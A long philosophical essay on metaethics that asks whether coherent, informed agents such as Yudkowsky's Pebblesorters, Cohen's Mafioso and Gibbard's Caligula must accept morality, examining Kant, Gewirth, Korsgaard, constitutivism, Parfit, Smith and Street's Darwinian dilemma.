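The problem is serious for absolutists because it remains even if there are objective facts about reasons, including that the Pebblesorters have a strong reason to spare the human. There may also be objective facts about reasons\*, including that the Pebblesorters have a strong reason\* to kill her. Yudkowsky could even technically satisfy Harman's definition of absolutism by insisting that everyone has strong reasons to do what is right, in the human sense of "reason". The Pebblesorters could then be p-absolutists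 in the same way.

Eklund calls the view that there are objective normative truths "mere realism". Many realists also want what he calls "ardent realism", the view that reality itself favours some acts over others. They might say that our concepts are privileged and the rival ones are not, but Eklund asks what "privileged" means. If it is a normative word, the other community's concepts will be privileged\*. If it is purely descriptive, we can ask why the property it describes should guide anyone's choices. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) argues that appealing to "naturalness", one candidate for such a privilege, only repeats the problem.

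Ardent realists can also try to show that no such rivals exist. Perhaps any word that plays the guiding role of "ought" must refer to what we ought to do. The twins and we would then be talking about the same thing, and at least one side would be wrong. Horgan and Timmons appeal to the intuition that the twins really disagree with us to argue against another kind of realist, but that intuition supports this kind. Eklund replies that it is mysterious how a word's role in guiding action could make it refer to one particular property. He adds that a more exotic community might have normative concepts with no close counterparts among ours, and we could still wonder whether to use their concepts or ours. The Pebblesorters may be such a community.

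Philosophers disagree about whether expressivism helps. According to *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual*, people avoid the problem only if they treat the question of what one ought to do as simply the question of what to do, which they answer by deciding. Eklund thinks that any way out open to expressivists is also open to others. He considers R. M. Hare, who held that moral judgments are prescriptions that apply universally and override other considerations, and tried to derive a form of consequentialism from these features. Even if the derivation works, Eklund can ask why anyone should make moral judgments rather than "moral\*" judgments, which have different features.

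Relativists accept many standards, but they too may need one that ranks above the rest. Harman says that a morality applies to a person if it would be rational for her to accept it. If "rational" has a rival, "rational\*", and it would be rational\* for her to accept a different morality, Harman has to explain why rationality, rather than rationality\*, decides which morality applies to her. A relativist can decline to explain this and say that there are facts about what one ought to do and facts about what one ought\* to do, but no further question about which to follow. Eklund suspects that this may be the right response. Ardent realists cannot give it, and neither can absolutists who think that a Pebblesorter's reasons count for more than its p-reasons, so the argument threatens them more than it threatens relativists.

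Some philosophers think the tie can be broken. Golub, in *Quasi-naturalism and the Problem of Alternative Normative Concepts*, grants that the imagined community could match any defense realists give of our concepts with a parallel defense of its own, and looks for an answer in a view he calls quasi-naturalism. McPherson (2017), in *Authoritatively Normative Concepts*, argues instead that the practical "ought" gets its authority from norms built into the activity of choosing non-arbitrarily. The Pebblesorters do not choose their heaps at random, so they may be engaged in that activity too. But norms that govern every non-arbitrary choice might require only that they sort consistently, which would not break the tie between them and the human.

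## Whether acting for reasons commits every agent to morality

The Pebblesorters act for reasons when they build their heaps. Immanuel Kant, Alan Gewirth and Christine Korsgaard each tried to show that morality follows from acting for reasons at all. If they are right, a Pebblesorter that kills a human for the sake of a heap violates a standard it has already accepted. Absolutists could then give Pebblesorters a reason to care about something besides heaps, which the comparison with mathematics could not provide.

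### From acting on principles to the moral law

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant holds that a moral law must be absolutely necessary, so the command not to lie must bind all rational beings, not only humans. He infers that morality must be based on the concept of a rational being in general rather than on human nature, because other rational beings might not share our feelings and inclinations.

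Kant begins by distinguishing rational beings from the rest of nature. A falling stone moves according to a law, but a rational being can act on its own idea of a law, and Kant calls this capacity a will. A person's maxim is the principle she actually acts on. In one of Kant's examples, a man's maxim is to borrow money when he needs it and promise to repay it, although he knows he never will.

Kant then asks what a categorical imperative could command. He reasons roughly as follows:

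1. A hypothetical imperative gets its content from an aim. A doctor who wants to cure a patient and a poisoner who wants to kill him need different instructions.
2. A categorical imperative does not depend on any such aim, so no aim can supply its content.
3. All that remains is the idea of a law that holds without conditions, and the requirement that the agent's maxim conform to it.
4. The imperative must therefore be to act only on a maxim that one can at the same time will to become a universal law.

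The borrower's maxim fails this test. If everyone in difficulty made false promises, nobody would believe them, and he could not borrow money this way. The maxim of a man who refuses to help anybody fails for a different reason. Kant thinks a world of such people could exist, but that the man cannot will it, because he will sometimes need help himself.

Critics find a gap between the third step and the fourth. The third step shows at most that a rational agent must act on principles that are valid for every rational agent. But "Everyone ought to do whatever best serves their own aims" could be such a principle, since it applies to everyone alike. An egoist can accept it without wanting other people to follow it, just as a chess player can think that both players ought to try to win without hoping that her opponent finds the best move. Kant's formula also requires that I be able to will that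 everyone act on my maxim, and this does not follow from the idea of a universally valid law.

Even if someone closed this gap, a Pebblesorter might pass the test, because Kant's formula condemns people who make exceptions for themselves, and a consistent fanatic doesn't. Its maxim might be to kill anyone who stands between a sorter and a correct heap. It can will that everybody act on this maxim, even if it gets in the way itself, because it cares more about the heap than about its own life. It sometimes needs help, but it can will a law of helping only those who build correct heaps.

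A second formula would rule out the killing. It requires us always to treat humanity, by which Kant means rational nature, as an end and never merely as a means. Much of the moral content of his system comes from this formula. According to an editor's note in the English translation, Kant's later *Metaphysics of Morals* bases fifteen of the sixteen ethical duties it lists on humanity as an end in itself, and only one, beneficence, on the idea of universal law.

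Kant argues for this formula briefly. He says that each human being necessarily regards his own existence as an end in itself, and that every other rational being regards its own existence in the same way and on the same rational ground. He concludes that rational nature is an end for everyone. This conclusion does not follow from the first two claims alone. If each of us regards our own existence as an end, then you value yours and I value mine, but that gives neither of us a reason to value the other's. Kant calls the claim about other rational beings a postulate and promises to support it in the last part of the book.

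There he argues from freedom. A rational being cannot think that something outside its reason steers its judgments, because it would then have to attribute them to an impulse. So it can act only under the idea that it is free. A free will still needs a law, and because that law cannot come from outside, the will must give it to itself. Kant identifies this with being subject to the moral law. But the same gap reappears, because a Pebblesorter that examines and endorses its aims also acts on a principle it regards as its own.

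Kant admits that his argument so far does not satisfactorily explain why the universal validity of our maxims should limit what we do. He also notices an apparent circle, in which we call ourselves free because we are subject to the moral law, and subject to the moral law because we are free. He tries to escape it by arguing that we can regard ourselves from two standpoints, as part of the world that the senses show us or as members of a world of understanding that lies behind it. Three years later, in the *Critique of Practical Reason*, he treated our awareness of the moral law as a "fact of reason" that needs no such derivation. This does not show that the moral law binds a Pebblesorter that has no such awareness.

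### Gewirth's argument from action to rights

Gewirth, an American philosopher, tried to reach a similar conclusion without Kant's account of freedom. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), he starts from what anyone must accept in doing anything on purpose. The argument is in the first person because each agent is supposed to work through it for itself:

1. I act voluntarily for some purpose, which I count as good.
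2. Whatever my purposes are, I need freedom and well-being to act successfully.
3. I must therefore count my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
4. I must therefore claim a right to them, which means holding that other agents ought not to take them from me.
5. I must claim this right simply because I am an agent with purposes.
6. I must therefore accept that every agent has the same right.

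The resulting principle, which Gewirth calls the principle of generic consistency, requires every agent to respect the freedom and well-being of others as well as its own. Gewirth argues that each agent must accept that all agents have rights, because an agent that denied this would contradict the fact that it is an agent. He does not try to prove directly that anybody has rights. If the argument works, someone who rejects morality is irrational, as Kant thought.

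The first step uses "good" in a very thin sense. A smoker who wishes she could quit still counts her next cigarette as good in this sense, because she wants it enough to light it. The second step is also plausible, since someone who is starving, badly injured or locked in a cell will have trouble achieving almost anything.

The third step needs a qualification, because people sometimes have purposes that matter more to them than their own survival. Gewirth's defenders allow that an agent may give up its freedom or its life if it understands what it is losing. But it cannot coherently pursue its purposes while being indifferent to what it needs to pursue them.

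Most of the controversy is about the fourth step. Williams, who argued that there are no external reasons, made the best-known objection in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). An agent that needs freedom will want others not to interfere with it, and will resist them if they do. But claiming a right means laying down a rule for other people, and an agent can want them not to interfere without doing that. Williams argues that the agent need not forbid or permit interference, because it need not be making rules for others at all.

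Suppose two passengers on a sinking ship run for the last seat in a lifeboat. Each needs the seat to go on doing anything at all, and each will try to stop the other from taking it. Each can still consistently think the other has excellent reasons to push past her.

To answer Gewirth's critics, Beyleveld (1991) classified their objections and tested them against a more rigorous reconstruction of the argument. In his version, an agent called Albert must accept that he ought to have freedom and well-being whenever possible, unless he is willing to accept the damage of losing them. Another agent, Brenda, could deprive him of them, and sometimes he will need her help to keep them. So Albert must hold that Brenda ought not to deprive him of them against his will, and that she ought to help him keep them, if she can, when he cannot do so alone. Only Albert can waive these demands on Brenda, so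 they amount to rights.

But the word "ought" can mean two things when Albert applies it to Brenda. He may mean only that his purposes require her to leave him alone. This follows from the earlier steps, but it gives Brenda no reason to leave him alone. When Albert generalises it, he has to accept only that Brenda's purposes require him to leave her alone, and he can accept that and still attack her. Or he may mean that Brenda has a reason to leave him alone. Generalising this would give him a reason to leave her alone too, which is what Gewirth wants. But the first three steps were about Albert's reasons, and they do not commit him to any view about Brenda's.

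Beyleveld disagrees, and has since offered another argument that he thinks refutes all scepticism about the fourth step. Suppose Albert is completely impartial, so he treats Brenda's need for freedom and well-being exactly as he treats his own. He must then grant her a right to them. But impartiality only requires him to take the same attitude to her need as he already takes to his own, so his attitude to his own need must already have been a claim to a right.

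A parallel case suggests that this ingenious argument fails. Suppose Albert thinks that he ought to pay his debts, and then becomes so impartial that he treats Brenda's debts as his own. He will conclude that he ought to pay hers too, but it does not follow that he always thought Brenda ought to pay his debts. Impartiality extends what Albert demands of himself, without showing that he already demanded anything of her.

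The last two steps are more secure than the fourth. If Albert claimed his rights because he was male, or clever, or called Albert, he would be admitting that he could be an agent without having them. According to the fourth step, no agent can admit this. So he has to claim them just because he is an agent, and he cannot consistently deny that Brenda is one too. Many critics also object to this part of the argument because it seems to turn self-interest into concern for others by logic alone. But if Albert had to make a claim on everyone merely as an agent, it would be hard for him to deny Brenda the same claim.

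Gewirth's argument is more effective against people who already accept that others are their equals. People who accept the Universal Declaration of Human Rights are an example, because Article 1 declares all human beings equal in dignity and rights. It would be insincere to tell someone that she has a right to do something and then deny her any right to what she needs to do it. So they have good reason to accept that all human agents have rights to basic freedom and well-being. But equality is a premise of this argument, and a Pebblesorter can reject that premise.

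Even if the whole argument worked, it would protect agents more directly than other creatures. Gewirth thought that beings who are partly agents have these rights in proportion to how close they come to being full agents. Beyleveld thinks that only full agents can have them, because only an agent can waive a right. On his view, a dog's pain would not count in itself, but harming the dog might violate the rights of an agent who cares about it. He would also protect the dog because it might be an agent without our knowing it, since nobody can observe agency directly. The same caution would apply to an android that behaved like an agent.

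### Korsgaard's argument and the Mafioso

Korsgaard's argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) starts from the ability to reflect on one's desires. A person who has an impulse can step back and ask whether to act on it. Wanting to act does not answer this question. She needs a reason, and she finds one by asking whether the impulse fits with a conception of herself that she values.

Korsgaard calls such a conception a practical identity. Someone may value herself as a mother, a nurse, a citizen or a friend, and each identity gives her reasons and obligations. A nurse who considers leaving in the middle of her rounds may find that she could not do so and still live with herself as a nurse. Foot had argued that obligations of this sort end when a person gives up the role. Korsgaard agrees that people can give up most of their roles, but she asks why they need any role at all.

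Korsgaard answers that we need practical identities because we are reflective beings who cannot act without reasons, and without any such identity we would have no reason to do one thing rather than another. She calls this reflective nature "humanity", much as Kant did. She argues that if I treat any particular identity as a source of reasons, I must also value the humanity that makes me need one. If I valued nothing about myself as a reflective being, I would have no reason to care whether I lived up to being a nurse or a friend.

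One can doubt this step even before considering other people. A singer who cares only about singing will value her lungs only because she needs them to sing. A Pebblesorter may likewise value its ability to reflect only because reflection lets it find the factors of large numbers. Korsgaard would say that a Pebblesorter also has to decide whether sorting is worth doing, and that in deciding it treats its own endorsement as important. But a Pebblesorter could reply that its endorsement matters only if it endorses the right heaps.

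G. A. Cohen pressed a related objection in a reply published in the same book. He describes an idealised Mafioso who sees no point in relieving suffering just because it is suffering, or in keeping promises just because they are promises, and who lives instead by a code of strength and honour. When the code requires him to do something hideous, he may be tempted to run away, but he forces himself to go through with it, as other people force themselves to do their duty. He reflects on his impulses, values himself under a description, and feels that he would lose himself if he betrayed it. Everything Korsgaard says about the source of obligation therefore seems true of him.

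Korsgaard accepts that the Mafioso's obligations are in a sense real, but she thinks he has a deeper obligation to give up his way of life. She argues that if he kept reflecting, he would see that he needs his code only because he is human, and that he must value humanity. He would then have to reject his code, because it requires him to treat other people's humanity as worthless.

Unlike Harman's calm professional killers, the Mafioso has the kind of conscience that Korsgaard's theory describes, so Cohen's example is a good test of whether the form of conscience determines its content. The example shows that a practical identity can require cruelty. Korsgaard can accept this only if the last part of her argument succeeds in showing that valuing one's own humanity requires valuing other people's. Otherwise, even a Mafioso who values his own humanity might care nothing for that of his victims.

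### Whether reasons can be private

Korsgaard gets from the value of one's own humanity to the value of other people's by arguing that reasons are public by nature, so that if something is a reason for me, it can also have force for you. She models this on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that there could not be a language that only one person could understand. A word means something only if there is a difference between using it correctly and merely seeming to, and on her reading this rules out essentially private meanings. She argues that reasons cannot be essentially private either.

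She also appeals to ordinary experience. If you torment a stranger and he shouts at you to stop, you cannot hear his words as mere noise. You hear that he is someone and that he is giving you a reason to stop. When he asks how you would like it if someone did that to you, you recognise that you would resent it and think your tormentor had a reason to stop. Unless you think only your pain gives others reasons, you have to admit that his gives you one.

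This describes well how most people respond to each other, but the analogy with language supports a weaker conclusion than Korsgaard draws. It suggests that you must be able to understand my reasons, which is different from sharing them. At an auction, for example, a collector may understand exactly why her rival wants a vase. She can use this to predict how high he will bid and still have no reason to let him win.

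The stranger's question doesn't force the Mafioso to share reasons either. He would dislike being tormented and would fight back, but he might not think that his tormentor was ignoring a reason. He might just think that the man was strong and that he himself had been careless. Like Gewirth's argument, this one works against him only if he already thinks that his own suffering gives other people reasons.

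In later work, Korsgaard gives the example of a student and a teacher trying to arrange a meeting. The student has another class right after the teacher's, so they look for a different time. The student's timetable counts as a reason for both of them, and they do not bargain over whose reasons matter. That is plausible, but it may be because they both want to meet. Someone planning an ambush would not treat his enemy's timetable as a reason in the same way.

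Harman's relativism requires that a consideration can be a reason for one person and have no force for another who lacks the relevant commitments. If Korsgaard is right that reasons are public, this is impossible. But her examples show people sharing reasons when they already care about each other or have something to do together, and neither is true of the Mafioso and his victims.

### The agent who declines to be an agent

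Korsgaard later argued that acting is a way of making oneself a unified agent, and that moral principles are among the standards one must meet to succeed. Philosophers call such views constitutivism because they derive standards for agents from what constitutes agency. Velleman, another constitutivist, held that action aims to make one's behaviour one's own, but he used this view to defend local moralities.

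Agency is usually compared to chess. Someone who moves her king three squares at a time is not playing chess, so the rules bind everyone who plays. If agency is like chess, anyone who acts at all must accept its rules. But a person can decline to play chess, and David Enoch argues that she could also decline to be an agent. His example is the "shmagent", who is very much like an agent but lacks the aim that supposedly makes someone an agent. *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* (Ferrero, 2009) quotes Enoch's shmagent, who answers, "I am perfectly happy being a shmagent," when told that he cannot count as an agent unless he aims at self-constitution.

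Enoch's challenge applies to any aim a constitutivist chooses, because someone can ask why he should be the kind of thing that has that aim. If there is a reason to be an agent, it must come from somewhere other than the rules of agency, just as a reason to play chess does not come from the rules of chess. Constitutivists would then have failed to explain where the authority of reasons ultimately comes from.

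Ferrero replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. First, it includes every other activity, because anyone who plays chess, signs a contract or walks out of a game is exercising agency. Second, agents cannot step outside agency to evaluate it. A chess player can leave the board and think about whether chess is worth her time, but someone who wonders whether to be an agent is already looking for reasons, which is part of being an agent. An agent can end its agency by taking a sleeping pill or even by suicide, but until then it must weigh reasons and choose effective means like any other agent. So a shmagent who takes part in the argument is an agent after all, and nobody has to answer one who doesn't take part.

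Enoch responds in *Shmagency Revisited* (2010) that the shmagent need not be a real opponent with a consistent position. Sceptics about knowledge may be unable to state their doubts without claiming to know something, but we still want to know what is wrong with those doubts. He gives the example of a philosopher who publishes a paper arguing that writing papers is bad for the mind. She may be embarrassed when someone points out the inconsistency, but her argument could still be correct, and those of us who write papers would have to answer it. Similarly, agents may want to know whether the standards of agency are worth following, even if nobody can ask this from outside agency.

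Ferrero's defenders can reply that the comparison is unfair. The critic of papers has given an argument that other writers can assess, whereas Enoch has only pointed out that one can ask for a reason to be an agent, without arguing that agency is bad. Ferrero himself claims that any such doubt has to come from inside agency, which leaves constitutivists free to look for an answer there. He does not claim that agency is guaranteed to justify itself.

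Constitutivists may also not need to give a reason for being an agent. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* argues that the nature of agency could give agents authoritative reasons to act even if there were no further reason to be an agent. Similarly, a thirsty woman has a reason to drink without first needing a reason to be thirsty.

These replies make it hard to dismiss constitutivism just by imagining a shmagent. They do not show that morality is among the standards of agency, and Ferrero explicitly leaves that question aside. By "agency" he means the ability to guide one's conduct by what one takes to be reasons, and to ask for and give such reasons. Agency in this sense is very hard to escape because it requires so little. The Mafioso has this ability, and so do the Pebblesorters, who constantly argue about heaps.

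A constitutivist could add a more demanding aim to the definition of agency, such as valuing everyone's humanity. But that definition might exclude the Pebblesorters, although they reason, plan and argue. Ferrero's reply to the shmagent would then fail against them, because they could ask why they should become "agents" in the new sense without contradicting themselves. So constitutivists need an aim that is demanding enough to produce morality but that nobody can lack while still giving and asking for reasons. Korsgaard thinks self-constitution is such an aim. The Mafioso is a problem for her here too, because his code seems to unify him very well.

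Some philosophers defend a weaker claim. Michael Bratman argues that the ability to make plans underlies much of what people value, including governing their own lives over time and acting together. Someone who rejects the norms of planning, such as the requirement to keep one's plans consistent, therefore has to give up a great deal else. Bratman does not claim that everyone must have a reason to be a planner, so the authority of these norms remains conditional. Few agents would want to reject them. The Pebblesorters would not, since building large heaps takes planning, but the norms do not require them to spare anyone who is not part of the plan.

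### Where a Pebblesorter can stop

Suppose a Pebblesorter is about to kill the human so that it can split the heap of 38 pebbles into two heaps of 19. Someone stops it just in time and takes it through Gewirth's argument.

It accepts the first step, because it counts two heaps of 19 as good. It accepts the second because it cannot split a heap when dead or tied up. It also accepts that it must value its own freedom and well-being, but only for the sake of heaps. It would die to complete an especially good heap, which the qualified form of the third step allows.

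The agent can stop at the fourth step and say, "I need this human not to kill me, and I will prevent her if I can. I don't claim that she has any reason to hold back." It has not denied being an agent or needing what it needs. Nor has it made an exception for itself, because it makes no claim about what anyone owes to anyone.

Gewirth might press the Pebblesorter to say whether the human may interfere. It can answer, as Williams suggests, that it does not issue permissions or prohibitions to humans. If it does use a word like "ought", it can explain that she p-ought not to interfere, meaning that interference would lead to fewer correct heaps. By the same standard, if the Pebblesorter were about to scatter a heap of 19 by mistake, she p-ought to stop it. Its demand for non-interference is therefore based on the heaps and not on its being an agent, so the fifth step does not follow.

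A Pebblesorter that stops at the fourth step cannot complain, if the human kills it first, that she wronged it or ignored a reason to spare its life. It can regret only the lost heaps. Most people would find it very hard to give up this kind of complaint. They resent being robbed or beaten, and they think that whoever did it should have cared about what it did to them. If someone who complains in this way then robs or beats somebody else, and can point to nothing about herself that her victim lacks, Gewirth and Korsgaard can fairly accuse her of inconsistency. They cannot make that accusation against a Pebblesorter that has never complained of being wronged.

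## Whether an agent can be coherent, informed and still mistaken about what matters

A Pebblesorter that stops at Gewirth's fourth step has made no mistake of fact or logic, but an absolutist can still say it is mistaken about what matters. Derek Parfit thought people could be mistaken in this way even about their own pain. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined a man who cares about his future in the ordinary way, except that he never cares what will happen to him on a future Tuesday.

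Derek Parfit imagined a man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. If a surgeon offers him an agonising operation next Tuesday or a slightly painful one next Wednesday, he chooses Tuesday. He has no superstition about Tuesdays, and he knows that he will be the one in agony and that it will feel as bad as it would on any other day. When Tuesday comes, he will mind the pain as much as anybody would. Parfit called this attitude Future Tuesday Indifference and thought it irrational, although it involves no false belief.

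### The agony argument

Parfit (2001) contrasts desire-based theories, on which all reasons for action come from the agent's desires or aims, with value-based theories, on which they come from facts about what is worth achieving. Williams's internal view belongs with the desire-based theories. Parfit later argued against all of them roughly as follows:

1. Everyone has a reason now to avoid agony in the future.
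2. Someone could know that he was going to be in agony, deliberate without error, and still have no present desire that avoiding it would serve.
3. On a desire-based theory, he would then have no reason to avoid it.
4. Desire-based theories are therefore false.

The older objection to subjectivist theories is that they give some people no reason to be moral. Sobel (2011) points out in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism* that many defenders of these theories are willing to accept that. The claim that someone might have no reason to avoid agony is much harder to accept.

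One possible objection to the second premise is that agony is, by definition, something a person wants to stop. Parfit agrees that a sensation counts as agony only if the person who has it strongly dislikes it. But nobody can dislike a sensation before having it. On Monday the man knows that he will desperately want the pain to stop, yet he has no desire to prevent it. In real life, a vivid impression of what the pain would be like would make most people want to prevent it. Sobel grants that it might not have this effect on everyone, and that other kinds of agent might lack the human tendency to be moved by such impressions.

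Sobel accepts the first premise and rejects the third. He proposes that someone who will have a reason to get something later has a reason now to help bring it about. On Tuesday the man will want to be out of agony, which gives him a desire-based reason to escape it. He therefore has a reason on Monday to book the operation for Wednesday, whether or not he cares on Monday. The principle requires people to serve whatever they will come to care about, without any judgment about what is worth wanting, much as the rule about taking suitable means requires them to serve whatever they already care about.

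Parfit says desire-based theories can appeal only to present desires. Sobel replies that this is a stipulation, and that if it excludes his view, supporters should give up the label and keep the view. Under that view, all reasons would still come from concerns that people have no reason to have.

Sobel's principle needs some limits. A decent man may know that he will become vicious and want to torture people, but it seems odd that this gives him a reason to buy the equipment now. Sobel sets such cases aside as difficult. Still, he has shown that someone can explain what is wrong with Future Tuesday Indifference without external reasons. This matters to absolutists, who hoped that the reason to avoid one's own agony would be an uncontroversial example of an external reason, and that others might follow. Sobel's principle only transfers reasons from a person's future to his present, so it gives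 the man with Future Tuesday Indifference no reason to care about anyone else's agony.

### Smith's claim that rational agents would converge

Smith bases people's reasons on what they would want if they were fully informed and coherent, and he hoped to derive reasons that everyone shares from rationality itself. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he held that a fully rational agent also makes its desires as unified as it can, for example by finding general aims that explain its particular ones and giving up those that don't fit. He claimed that all such agents would have the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances. They could still order different drinks, because their tastes are part of their circumstances, but they would agree that a person who likes only beer should order beer.

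If Smith is right, absolutists do not need external reasons, because any agent could come to care about other people through sound deliberation, whatever desires it started with.

Sobel describes how Smith applies the idea of coherence to Future Tuesday Indifference. In Smith's view, a man who cares about future agony on every day except Tuesday draws an arbitrary distinction, and his desires would be more unified if he dropped it. Parfit rejects this explanation, arguing that a distinction is arbitrary only if nothing about the two things gives anyone a reason to prefer one of them. To call the man's preference arbitrary, Smith must already think that an ordeal's being less painful is a reason to care less about it, and that its falling on a Tuesday is not. These are claims about what is worth caring about, and they do not follow from coherence alone.

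To illustrate Parfit's point, let "nagony" mean agony on any day except Tuesday. The man has a single, exceptionless aversion to nagony, and by his standards the rest of us are inconsistent, because we avoid nagony and also some experiences that are not nagony. We will answer that nagony is an artificial category and that what matters is how the experience feels. That is surely right, but he denies it. Sobel can reply more easily by pointing out that on Tuesday the man himself will want the pain to stop.

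### Fully imagined eccentrics

Even if unity counts against the man who ignores Tuesdays, it does not obviously count against the ideally coherent Caligula, whom the philosopher Allan Gibbard named after the Roman emperor. This Caligula wants above all to make other people suffer. He has no false beliefs about his victims and does not need to tell himself that they deserve it. He can imagine their pain in detail, which only encourages him, and he will give up his own comfort and safety to cause more of it. One aim explains everything he does, so his desires are more unified than those of a woman who cares about her children, her garden and justice and has never worked out how to rank them.

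The philosopher Sharon Street calls such characters ideally coherent eccentrics. In *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), she argues that philosophers feel sure these eccentrics are mistaken only because they have not fully imagined them. People tend to picture Caligula as a human tyrant. Human tyrants usually want admiration, fear death and have loved somebody, so it is reasonable to suspect that something in them would respond to an argument. The ideally coherent Caligula has nothing in him that a plea for mercy could reach. He is more like Harman's Martians than a Roman emperor, and it is less clear what we would mean by calling him irrational.

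Street treats the man who ignores Tuesdays in a similar way. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) separates two readings of the case. On one, his preferences change at midnight and he bitterly regrets having booked the operation. On Monday he might hire guards to hold him down, and on Tuesday he would try to bribe them. This looks more like a conflict between two people than like one person reasoning badly. On the other, his preferences do not change at midnight and he doesn't mind what happens on the operating table, so by Parfit's own definition he is not in agony.

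This does not cover every version of the story. The man might scream in agony on Tuesday and hate every second, but still stand by the choice he made on Monday, as a hunger striker stands by hers while hating the hunger. Many people will still think he has made a terrible mistake, even when they imagine him in more detail.

Street accepts that Caligula has reason to torment people if that follows from his own values. According to a comment on the philosophy blog exapologist (2013), she asks readers to set aside their linguistic intuitions when they think about him. That seems fair, because "he has good reason to do it" often expresses approval, and Street does not approve. Like Harman, she can say that we have every reason to stop him.

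Realists think that some truths about value do not depend on anyone's attitudes, so they can answer that coherence is not the only standard an agent's values must meet. A conspiracy theorist can make his beliefs coherent by explaining away each piece of evidence and still be wrong about the moon landings. Parfit distinguishes procedural requirements on how people deliberate from substantive requirements on what they care about, and says that people can meet the procedural ones whatever they care about. A realist can therefore agree with Street that Caligula deliberates perfectly, but hold that he is mistaken about what there is reason to do and that his strange psychology explains why he cannot see it.

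Realists are charged with having to show that Caligula is incoherent. They can reply that he is coherent and well informed but mistaken about what matters. I find this a good answer, but Caligula can say the same about people who pity their victims. The two sides cannot both be right about the same independent truths, and a realist who thinks that we are right needs to explain how we came to be right.

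### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Street had already argued that realists cannot give such an account. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, starts from the premise that natural selection has greatly influenced what human beings value. As evidence, she sets common judgements beside imaginary opposites, including these:

| What people commonly think | An imaginary opposite |
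|---|---|
| If something would help me survive, that is a reason to do it | It is a reason not to do it |
| We owe more to our own children than to strangers | We owe more to strangers |
| If someone has treated me well, that is a reason to treat her well | It is a reason to harm her |
| If someone has deliberately harmed me, that is a reason to avoid or punish him | It is a reason to seek him out and reward him |

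Creatures that lived by the right-hand column would leave few descendants. Street also notes that chimpanzees seem to feel drawn to help others who have groomed them or shared food with them.

Street thinks natural selection worked on tendencies simpler than moral beliefs, such as a bird's pull towards feeding its chicks, and that these later influenced what people judged when they could reflect and speak. If we had evolved more like lions, males might feel that the situation called for killing another male's young, and females might not hold it against them. Our considered moral views would presumably be different too. Street admits that her evolutionary story is speculative and presents her argument as conditional on its being roughly right.

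Realists have to say how evolution's influence on our evaluative judgements relates to the independent truths about value. If they say there is no relation, it would take extraordinary luck for our judgements to be mostly true. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat.

One could reply that people have guided their values by reflecting on them and revising them. Street agrees that reflection has had a large influence, but we have to rely on some values to reflect on others. If our starting values had nothing to do with the truth, we have only been checking unreliable judgements against other unreliable judgements.

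Realists can say that natural selection favoured ancestors who could recognise the truth about value. Parfit suggested that human beings were selected for responding to reasons, as cheetahs were for speed. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a simpler one is better. A reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface helps an animal because it connects a situation with a useful response. The feeling that one must protect one's child does the same. Parents who had this feeling left more descendants, whether or not it was true that they ought to protect their children. This explanation needs no independent truths about value, and it accounts for the particular judgements that people tend to make.

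Street herself avoids the problem by denying that truths about reasons are independent of our attitudes. On her view, our judgements about our reasons match the truth because our own values, after reflection, determine that truth. This also commits her to saying that a coherent Caligula is right about his own reasons.

### Replies to the dilemma

Some realists defend the idea that people evolved to detect value. Artiga (2015) argues in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* that the three main objections to this idea fail. The idea is most plausible for naturalist realists. If goodness consisted in helping a group cooperate, for instance, our ancestors might have benefited from noticing it, as they did from noticing ripe fruit. But an absolutist must then explain why Caligula, who can also detect this property, has reason to care about it.

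Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists can escape the evolutionary challenge to their view whether a certain normative claim is true or false. Such an argument could use the claim that survival is usually good. Natural selection favoured creatures that valued what kept them and their children alive, so if the claim is true, it has given us many true beliefs about value without giving us any power to detect value. If the claim is false, much of what we believe about value is wrong, and realists should admit it. Either way, the real question is whether survival is good, and evolution makes that no harder to answer.

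Street's supporters can object that we trust the claim about survival only because we evolved to. Beings that had evolved like lions could vindicate their own values in the same way, starting from the claim that it is good to kill another male's young. The realist can reply that we also have to use our eyes to check our eyesight, and we don't conclude from this that our eyesight is unreliable. This reply lets us go on trusting our own judgements, but the lion-like beings can make the same reply, so it gives us no argument to offer them.

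The course handout *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) explains a further objection. Many critics think that if Street's argument refutes realism about reasons for action, it also refutes realism about reasons for belief, and few people want to say that what we have reason to believe depends on our attitudes. Street has a partial answer, which is that selection favours some true beliefs. An animal that wrongly believes there is no predator nearby gets eaten because there is one. But it is a further fact that a footprint is evidence of a predator, and an animal would survive just as well if it merely tended to believe a predator was nearby when it saw the footprint. Street can avoid the objection by accepting that reasons for belief also depend on our attitudes, though many philosophers will be reluctant to agree.

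### Whether the alternative judgements conflict with ours

Other critics question whether the imagined judgements conflict with ours. Dogramaci (2021), in *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?*, notes that Street compares our position to having bought a ticket in a lottery, where nearly every other path that evolution might have taken leads to false beliefs. The comparison works only if people on those paths would contradict us. If they use the word "wrong" to mean something else, they can deny that infanticide is "wrong" without disagreeing with us, and both their beliefs and ours may be true.

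Dogramaci interprets what such people would mean using the principle that, within limits, the correct interpretation of people's beliefs is the one that makes most of those beliefs true. He thinks Harman and Street rely on something like this principle when they conclude that moral claims are true relative to a framework. He thinks it instead supports the conclusion that each community has its own moral concept, which applies to roughly the things the community applies it to. On this view, moral claims don't refer to a framework, so when we say that it is wrong to torture a pig for fun, what we say is simply true.

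Dogramaci assigns concepts to communities because individuals normally defer to the people around them about what words mean. A racist congressman therefore has no private concept of justice that makes him right. Likewise, if a lone Caligula in Rome told his neighbours that torture was right, he would be using their concept and would be mistaken. But a planet of Caligulas would have its own concept, and most of what they said with it would be true. It is strange that Caligula could become correct by joining enough people like him, though in another sense he would only be using a different concept.

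Street anticipated part of this reply. She says that if different communities' words pick out different properties, no standard independent of everyone's attitudes makes one community's sense of "good" better than another's. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* endorses Timothy Williamson's response, which is to ask why that should stop both communities from stating truths that do not depend on anyone's mind.

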